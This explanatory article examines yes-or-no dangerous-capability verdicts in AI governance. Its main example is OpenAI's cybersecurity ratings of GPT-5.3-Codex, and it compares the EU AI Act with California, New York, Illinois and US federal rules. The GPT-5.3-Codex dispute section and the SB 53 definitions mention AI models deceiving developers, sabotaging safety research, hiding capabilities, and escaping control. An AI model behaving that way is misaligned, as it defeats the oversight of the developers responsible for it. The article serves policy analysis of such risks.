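# Bright-line capability verdicts in AI regulation and accountability

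## What a yes-or-no capability verdict is and how a developer reaches one

A capability verdict is a recorded yes-or-no finding on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a specified dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. The company that built the model normally makes the finding after testing and before release, and the finding determines which precautions the company must take. In February 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, would be the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, and it applied the safeguards required at that level. The verdict for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was "no"; OpenAI described it as very capable in cybersecurity but short of High.

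Companies devised these verdicts for their own internal rules, and legislators have since begun to base legislation on them. The verdicts are appealing because they are definite, but the evidence for them comes in degrees.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could add to risks to public safety and security. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, gives the examples of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. Many such abilities also have good uses. For example, the maker of a web browser could use a model that finds flaws in it to fix them, while a thief could use the same model to exploit them.

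A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in some domain. Models rarely perform their best on the first attempt, so testers work to draw out their best performance, a process called elicitation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers run the model at its highest settings, use a variant that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, and give it the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. If the company plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers should also retrain it, since an attacker could. Even then, OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. A test can show that a model is able to break into a system, but a failed attempt doesn't rule that out, since a better prompt might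 have worked.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which capabilities require stronger protection and what it will do when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is the level of ability, described in the framework, at which the stronger protection starts. The first frameworks date from September 2023. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve companies had one by December 2025, and that nine of the twelve used capability thresholds.

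Developers and lawmakers can also set thresholds for compute or risk instead of capability. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A risk threshold caps the estimated harm from releasing it, stated as a probability and a severity. Aviation regulators use risk thresholds, such as a maximum chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they can base their estimates on well-understood failure modes and a long record. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability thresholds as a compromise, because capabilities are more closely tied to the danger than training compute is and, for now, are easier for developers to measure than risk. Capability thresholds still don't account for context, since the damage a model that writes attack code will do depends on who can use it and what protections surround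 it.

### From a threat scenario to a decision

OpenAI's framework is a good running example because the company has published both the rules and a series of verdicts under them. The current text is version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI has been rewriting it since August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But its levels were still in use that November, when the company rated a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, at the top of the scale, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026).

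A developer starts with a threat scenario, an account of how a model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet these criteria. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that all the severely harmful past incidents the company studied required the same three skills: finding advanced exploits (working attacks that use a software flaw), automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice.

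Under the threshold's wording, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do that by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

A model can also reach the Critical level in either of two ways. In the first, a model equipped with tools finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and builds working exploits for them without human intervention. In the second, a person gives the model only a broad goal, and the model devises and carries out a novel attack strategy against well-defended targets. The Critical level is meant to cover a kind of threat without precedent, whereas High covers a large increase in attacks that already exist.

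No test measures either description directly, so the company picks proxies. OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. For GPT-5.3-Codex it used three:

- a set of professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string;
- CVE-Bench, where the model probes web applications for real flaws without seeing their source code;
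- the Cyber Range, an emulated network that the model must attack in several steps.

OpenAI acknowledged that the puzzles follow scripted attack paths, that CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and that the Cyber Range has no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder. It therefore treats strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High.

Because of that choice, failing any one test supports a "no", subject to the doubt about elicitation, but passing all of them supports only a "maybe". GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not exclude it, and would take a precautionary approach. This is a cannot-rule-out finding, meaning that the developer says the evidence does not exclude a capability but does not assert that the model has it. In the public record, it appears under the same label as a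 "yes".

The scores behind the change of label were close. OpenAI attributed the earlier "no" for GPT-5.2-Codex to a lack of operational consistency, which it measured with CVE-Bench. The older model scored 87% on CVE-Bench and the newer one 90%, and they scored the same on the puzzles. The different verdicts must have come from those three points, the Cyber Range, or other evidence.

Developers also use judgment to set indicative thresholds. One of the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) asks a model to predict how mutations change the behaviour of SHP2, a well-studied human protein, as a stand-in for the skill of designing something harmful. OpenAI set the threshold at an R² of 0.60, where R² is roughly the share of the variation in laboratory results that the predictions account for. It based the figure on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and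 said that setting it was difficult. Astra scored 0.40, well below the threshold, but another panel might have set the threshold elsewhere. Tests can also become too easy to be informative. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag puzzles because its models were scoring too close to the maximum.

Test results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior OpenAI staff whom the company's leadership appoints. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may bring in expert attackers or outside evaluators. Under the framework, a finding rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and a score above the indicative threshold does not determine the finding by itself. The group only makes a recommendation to management. The chief executive, or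 someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may make it without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The last step is to apply safeguards. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls against theft of the model, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

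### What "bright line" runs together

People who call a threshold like Critical a bright line may mean any of three things. The criterion may be observable, so that different people applying it to the same facts agree. The answer may be yes or no, with no middle category. Or the consequence may follow automatically, with no further decision about whether to respond. Strictly, the term refers only to the first property. Ordinary laws, such as speed limits, often have all three, but a rule can have one without the others.

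The Critical cybersecurity level has a yes-or-no answer. On paper, reaching it automatically halts development, although OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending the halt. But the level has no observable criterion. Its definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", how much defence makes a target "hardened", or how far a strategy must depart from known ones to be "novel". Two competent engineers could read the same test logs and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

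Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects similar complaints about the first generation of safety frameworks. For example, reasonable observers could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from the earlier version of OpenAI's framework. He cites the British government's 2023 recommendation that companies tie thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The Critical definition does not meet that standard, and it is hard to see how any short verbal description of such an ability could.

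A training-compute figure passes because it has all three properties. An engineer can calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and the hours they ran, and a second engineer with the same records will get nearly the same number. The total is either above or below the line, and a statute can impose a duty when the total crosses it, as the European Union's AI Act does at 10^25 operations.

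But compute measures capability only indirectly. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less training, so a fixed compute threshold can exclude a small dangerous model and include large harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that compute is at best a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Its members have an interest in where regulators draw such lines, but the technical point holds regardless. Compute is the easiest quantity for outsiders to check, while the descriptions that track danger more closely need interpretation.

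### Saying "15%" instead

Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, the developer could use the same evidence to report a probability, such as a 15% chance that the model has the capability. This differs from a benchmark score, since solving 15% of a set of puzzles does not imply any particular probability that a model can attack a power grid. It also differs from a risk estimate, which concerns the harm that follows from release and so depends on safeguards and attackers as well as on what the model can do.

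A probability gives a regulator more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Two companies could both answer "no" when one privately puts the chance that its model has the capability at 2% and the other at 40%, and a regulator would surely want to treat those models differently. If a developer puts three successive models at 5%, 15% and 40%, the regulator can also see them approaching the threshold, whereas three verdicts of "no" give no warning before the fourth model turns out to be a "yes". And a regulator who knows the probability can weigh it against the size of the possible harm.

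On the other hand, if a developer estimates a 15% chance that its model has a Critical capability, somebody still has to decide whether that calls for a halt, stronger security or nothing at all. Unless a rule settles this beforehand, the developer will decide after seeing the estimate, when it has a product waiting to be released. With a yes-or-no verdict, the safety framework already specifies the response. The verdict also puts the company on record with a claim that later events can contradict. If the company states that its model lacks a capability and the model then displays it, the company was wrong, whereas no single case can refute an estimate of 15%, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Checking whether such estimates are accurate would take a long run of forecasts, and frontier models are not released often enough to supply one quickly.

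The probability that a model has a capability also depends on how that capability is defined. A company that reports 15% for Critical has relied on some reading of "many" and "hardened", as has a company that reports "no". Two developers could report 15% and 30% for equally able models because they read the definition differently. The figure may also be falsely precise when it comes from a handful of experts interpreting test results that everyone involved considers imperfect.

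A developer could publish both a verdict and a numerical estimate of its uncertainty. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the company applies a label that brings safeguards into force and explains that it was unsure, but doesn't give a number for how unsure.

Advocates of yes-or-no verdicts argue that a duty tied to a definite finding should be easier to enforce, because a regulator can point to the finding and to the missing safeguard. They also argue that the finding should be easier to audit, since an outside reviewer can check a stated claim against the evidence, and that it should make companies answerable to the public, who can compare a company's conduct with the line it published. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar case for thresholds in general. It argues that setting them in advance creates accountability and helps outside oversight, and that safety decisions tend to become ad hoc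 without them.

These claims are easiest to believe when the developer knows whether its model has the capability. OpenAI did not know this for GPT-5.3-Codex. Six months later, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was unsure again, this time about whether Astra had reached the Critical level. A law that accepts only "yes" or "no" needs a rule for developers who honestly cannot tell.

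## What the EU AI Act and American law make turn on a yes or no

So far, legislators have mostly avoided that problem by asking questions that developers can answer. The European Union's AI Act and the new state laws in California and New York cover a company based on the computation it used in training, its revenue, or both. A model's capabilities become relevant later under each law, and the developer usually assesses them.

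### Europe: a capability question with a compute answer

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the European market under its own name. A general-purpose model can perform many distinct tasks competently, and systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced ones. These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks the models pose across the Union, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. If their models are open-source, they also lose the exemptions that other open-source developers get.

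The European Commission's *Article 51* page carries the wording in force on 27 July 2026. Under that wording, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission, the Union's executive body, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

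The answer to this yes-or-no question about capability depends on how the model compares with other models. Nobody has to find that it can do any particular dangerous thing, so the answer is not strictly a capability verdict. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) accepted that, because the test is comparative, the level is not fixed and will probably rise as models improve. Two equally able models could therefore get different answers if their providers notified the Commission two years apart.

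That definition would be hard to apply on its own, so the Act adds a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats something as true until the affected party shows otherwise. If a provider has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. According to *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, such thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality, capability and risk. In its guidelines, the European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but prefers it for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

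In practice, whether a model is covered depends almost entirely on the presumption. Read literally, Article 51 would also cover a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations if its abilities matched those of the best models, and its provider would have duties from the day the model reached that level. But the European Commission writes in its published answers to common questions that providers below 10^25 need not notify it or meet the safety and security obligations unless it has designated their model. Under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, the only other event that requires notice is a heavy modification of a model already in the class. So a developer never has to determine how capable its model is to learn whether it is covered.

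### Notice and rebuttal

Developers allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of foreseeing that it will cross the threshold, or of discovering during training that it has. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it.

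Providers have some choice in how they count the computation used to train a model. They may calculate it from the model's architecture or from the hardware they used. They must include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible, but they may leave out the computation used to train the model that generated it. The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large training run as one model, whatever name it sells under. A developer like OpenAI issues a new verdict for each release, so one European classification could cover several releases that the developer itself rates differently.

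A provider can contest the classification when it gives notice by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks (European Commission, *Article 52*). The natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The guidelines require the provider to support its case with whatever it knows about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. Since notice may come before training ends, these results can be forecasts based on how earlier models improved with scale. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the data, the training techniques and the tools the model is likely to use.

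The provider must produce this evidence, and its arguments must be substantial enough to count as "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. A provider that cannot tell whether its model will match the leading models therefore cannot meet this standard. It is sensible for the provider to bear the risk of doubt, since it has the model and the test results and the Commission has neither. According to its answers to common questions, the Commission may take uncertainties in the evidence into account, consider information that arrives later, and set conditions for reassessing the case.

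A provider cannot argue that its model presents no systemic risk because it has installed safeguards such as good filters. The Commission reasons that safeguards reduce a risk the model still poses, and that the provider can rely on them later to show how it has met its duties. Those duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the Commission is considering the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the provider is notified. If it is inclined to reject them, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its response, and the final decision must include reasons.

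Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, presumes that a service above certain user and revenue thresholds is an important gateway. Companies can rebut this presumption, under a provision worded almost the same as the AI Act's. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser met the thresholds but were not gateways. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to rebut the presumption, and lost again before the EU's General Court in 2024. These cases show that a numerical threshold can work as a presumption that companies can overturn. But an established platform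 has plenty of evidence about its market position, while a company disputing the classification of an unfinished AI model may have little more than a forecast.

### Designation, and what the Commission has done so far

A compute threshold will miss some models, so the Commission can also designate a particular model as subject to the duties. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It must base the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists the model's number of parameters, data set quality or size, training computation, input and output types, results on benchmarks and evaluations, autonomy, access to tools, and reach among business and individual users.

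A finding about dangerous abilities could bring a model into the European class only through the benchmark and autonomy criteria. Even for these, the annex lists factors to weigh and sets no pass mark, and a model could qualify through its reach with no finding that it can do anything dangerous. The annex's only number with legal force is 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Once a provider has made a model available to at least that many, the annex presumes that the model has a high impact on the market.

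The Commission must justify a designation. The provider's duties start when it learns of the decision, unless the Commission is designating the model because the provider failed to give a required notice. In that case, they start from the moment the model met the condition. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment, but it needs objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. It can't just argue again that the Commission was wrong, although it could presumably do so in court. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

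Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no such list was publicly known, nor was any designation or decision on a rebuttal. Unannounced decisions may exist, since a provider has little reason to publicize its argument that its model was not especially capable. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published as its powers over these models took effect on 2 August, mentions a complaints tool and a new scientific adviser but no classified models. It also reports that the scientific panel had only recently met for the first time, so the panel had probably issued few alerts, if any.

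The Commission's first visible steps concerned the duties, not who has them. In late August, its AI Office sent formal requests for information to model providers. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29.

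The threshold is also still 10^25. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. In February 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, described an internal document in which the Commission had given the designation criteria a lower priority. The Commission does have research to draw on. Its Joint Research Centre coordinated experts on how to classify models from September 2024 to June 2025, and the resulting series of six reports, announced in October 2025 (JRC, 2025), includes one on compute thresholds.

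Delay in updating the number matters more here than it would with an ordinary numerical rule, because the number approximates a definition that shifts as models improve. Only models that match the most advanced belong in the class, yet the presumption covers every model above a level that was advanced in 2023. Providers of the models in between have a reasonable argument for being removed from the class. Those that don't argue carry duties that the definition would not give them, but if they all do, the Commission has to make dozens of the capability comparisons that the number was meant to avoid. Raising the number would fix that, but it would also exclude highly capable models that were trained efficiently, and the Commission would have to find and designate those one by one.

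Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk rather than resolving it, producing a legal category that is flexible and uncertain. This seems right for designation and rebuttal. It is less convincing for entry into the class, because a developer can usually calculate before training starts whether its model will fall within it.

Classification also leaves the provider to assess the more dangerous capabilities. Once a model is in the class, the provider has to find out whether it could, for example, help someone attack a power grid, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) criticizes the Office for enforcing against definitions that still depend partly on providers' own criteria. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing,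 and according to the paper, nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. The Commission can run its own tests under procedures in force since 10 August 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page sets out. It is unclear how much the Commission will rely on these tests.

### California: fixed scope, self-made thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the European one. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue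 in the previous calendar year.

Unlike under the European rule, a company can't avoid coverage by showing that its model performs badly, and no state official can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The developer uses its own training records and accounts to determine whether it is covered. If it gets this wrong and the Attorney General sues, the state has to prove with documents and arithmetic that the company was over both thresholds.

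The history of the 10^26 threshold suggests that lawmakers will tolerate more error in a line like this when lighter duties follow from it. The number comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report models above 10^26 operations to the federal government and which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. His objection still applied, but a crude threshold does less damage in SB 53 because the duties are much lighter. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish, report and follow their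 own rules.

The California legislature also set criteria for changing its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple the determination is, and its "external verifiability", meaning whether people other than the developer can check it. These criteria are closer to the case for bright lines than anything else in these laws, but they apply only to who and what the law covers, and they weigh against using capability to decide that. A developer does not know before training what a model will be able to do, testing is complicated, and outsiders rarely see all the results. If the department follows the criteria, it will probably keep using compute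 and revenue, or something much like them.

Capability verdicts enter SB 53 through the safety framework that a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds may be tiered. The statute defines catastrophic risk, in outline, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

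Under SB 53, the state defines the harm and the developer decides which abilities signal it, so the developer's threshold may not match the state's definition. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, with its thousands of victims, sets a far higher bar than California's. A model could in principle be dangerous enough to concern the state and still fall below a threshold the company set with much larger disasters in mind. SB 53 does not let the state rewrite that threshold, but it does require the company to follow its framework once published. A "yes" under the company's own test can therefore turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The developer makes that finding on its own evidence, and the statute contains no rule for cases where the evidence is unclear.

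The bill came closer to requiring public verdicts in July 2025, when committee amendments dealt with the disclosure of exceeded thresholds, but the final text has no separate clause requiring a developer to declare that a model has crossed one. When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. The results should include any crossed threshold, and a developer that left it out would be taking a legal risk. But a developer could comply by describing its findings without stating outright that the model crossed a threshold, and it may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Crossing a threshold also does not count as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report to the state within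 15 days.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have had to make this difficult yes-or-no judgment before every release, with no number to guide it. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

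New York's RAISE Act, as amended, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers. As in California, each company sets its own capability thresholds.

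Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. The main difference is that SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors must examine how a company applied its framework, but the duties in SB 315, like those in its two predecessors, apply to a company because of the kind of developer it is, not because of a finding that its model is dangerous.

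The three states have therefore converged on one design, and New York did so by giving up its more ambitious test, a ban on unreasonable risk. Such a ban addresses legislators' concerns more directly than a count of operations does, but it also exposes a company to penalties for a judgment on which competent engineers could disagree.

### Washington: secret tests and an export order

Congress has passed no comparable statute. In June 2026 the President issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order provides for designating a "covered frontier model" and for classified benchmarking (capability tests whose contents the government keeps secret). Of the American schemes, this is the closest to a capability verdict by a public authority, because officials rather than developers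 judge what a model can do, and they use test results, not training records.

There are good reasons to classify the tests. Questions that test a model's knowledge of weapons can be dangerous to publish, and a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them. But a company that hasn't seen the tests can't predict the result or dispute it in detail. A provider facing designation in Europe can at least read the criteria in Annex XIII and seek reassessment. On paper, a "yes" should matter less in the United States, because the framework is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

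Events that same month cast doubt on the disclaimer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, treats the result as a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

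People who favour published thresholds sometimes argue that such thresholds restrain governments as well as companies. If officials may step in only when a model crosses a stated threshold, a company below it can plan a release with some confidence, and a court can check the officials' actions against it. The June action gives this argument some support. Because there was no public threshold for withdrawing a model, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's two models differed in any relevant way from others that the department left alone, or what had changed by 1 July.

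Publishing a threshold probably would not have prevented the withdrawal, because the executive order already disclaimed licensing and the department acted under a separate power. A threshold protects a company only if officials can't legally act until a model crosses it, and only if those officials can't remove it. The Commerce Department published a threshold in January 2025, in a rule that required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule. California's attorney general, by contrast, can't extend SB 53 to a model below 10^26 operations, because that would require new legislation.

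A bright-line threshold would have made even less difference for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to a government request and there was no formal order to compare with a threshold. A published threshold might have given the company grounds to refuse, but a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may not want to use them.

### Where capability verdicts enter the law

The statutory triggers in force are based mainly on compute, and those in the American states also use revenue. In Europe, however, compute only creates a presumption about capability. Capability verdicts come later, through official designation or frameworks that developers write for themselves.

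| Rule | Yes-or-no question | Who answers, and from what | Who bears the burden | What follows from "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | More than 10^25 operations? | Provider, from training plans and records | Provider, to show the model is not among the most advanced | Risk assessment, mitigation, incident reports, security |
| EU designation | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the most advanced models? | Commission, from the Annex XIII criteria | Commission at first; provider if it seeks reassessment | The same duties |
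| Scope of SB 53 and RAISE | More than 10^26 operations, and more than $500 million in revenue? | Developer, from training records and accounts | State, if it sues | A published framework and incident reports |
| Thresholds in state-mandated frameworks | Has the model reached the developer's own capability threshold? | Developer, from its own tests | State, if it alleges a breach | Whatever the framework promises |
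| June 2026 federal order | Is this a "covered frontier model"? | Federal officials, with classified benchmarking available | No public rule | Early government access, voluntary on paper |

This division of labour uses compute as a first filter, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, and reserves expensive testing for a short list of companies. But the company that wants to sell a model still decides whether it is dangerous. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with more than 10^26 operations, the European duties and California's publication duties applied whatever the company concluded about cybersecurity. The "High" label mattered in California because OpenAI's own framework attached extra safeguards to it, and state law now requires the company to follow its framework.

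## Enforceability: whether a definite verdict makes a duty easier to enforce

The argument that capability verdicts make duties enforceable has three premises:

1. A regulator can enforce a duty only if it can prove a breach.
2. A recorded verdict is a fact that a regulator can prove.
3. Once a developer has recorded the verdict, the duty follows without any fresh judgment.

To enforce a duty, a regulator needs proof of a breach, the legal power to act, and a penalty that the company will notice. Proving a breach means showing both that the duty applied and that the company didn't perform it, and a verdict helps only with the first.

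A developer's published "yes" is easy to prove. OpenAI wrote in a public document that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, so a regulator wouldn't need an expert witness to prove that it did. A "no" is much less useful to a regulator because no duty follows from it. To enforce a duty, the regulator has to prove that the developer should have said "yes", which means arguing over test scores, elicitation and the meaning of words like "hardened". Advocates of verdicts hoped to avoid that argument. Verdicts therefore mainly help regulators against developers that have already conceded the capability, or at least the possibility of it.

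Even then, the duty may not follow automatically. California's new law had been in force for about five weeks when GPT-5.3-Codex showed why.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI published the model's system card on 5 February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's own safety framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The complaint concerned protections that the framework ties to the High label before large-scale internal use. They are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had given the model the High label but did not appear to have put the protections in place.

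OpenAI stood by the label but said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these protections only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI had already set out this reading in a note in the system card and promised to make it explicit in later versions of the framework. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

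If the duty did apply, a breach would have been fairly easy to prove. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check actions before they took effect. The card concedes that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. Whether OpenAI had breached the duty therefore depended almost entirely on what the framework meant.

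Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the second version was new, had already found them unclear. It listed the misbehaviour protections among the consequences of High cyber capability, added "probably", and said in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. The commentary is scathing about OpenAI's safety record, so it is good evidence that the company didn't invent the ambiguity as an excuse in February. It also shows that outsiders could see the problem. The Midas Project seems right to argue that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

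The commentary also notes that the framework lists a lack of autonomy among the claims a company can use to show that a model is safe. This suggests another reading, in which the duty applies to every High model and the company can satisfy it by showing that the model isn't autonomous enough to cause harm. That reading would put the burden of proof on OpenAI, which on its own reading has no duty until somebody finds that the model is autonomous.

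There was much doubt about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for such autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Its spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these proxies and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Yet the system card also says that the model's performance on the emulated network suggested improved long-horizon autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the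 autonomy OpenAI had in mind, because OpenAI had not said how much autonomy it meant.

OpenAI also handled doubt about the two capabilities in opposite ways. It answered "yes" on High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, and "no" on sufficient autonomy because it had no evidence of it. Either policy is defensible, but a developer that can choose between them for each capability has a lot of control over which duties it owes.

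Defenders of verdicts can fairly blame the dispute on the framework's drafting. If it had read "High in cybersecurity, with or without long-range autonomy", that wording would have settled the dispute. The label also kept everyone from arguing about puzzle scores. But if the framework had clearly stated the rule OpenAI preferred, the duty would still have depended on a second capability finding, for which the company had no good test.

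### What California's attorney general has done

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In February the office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

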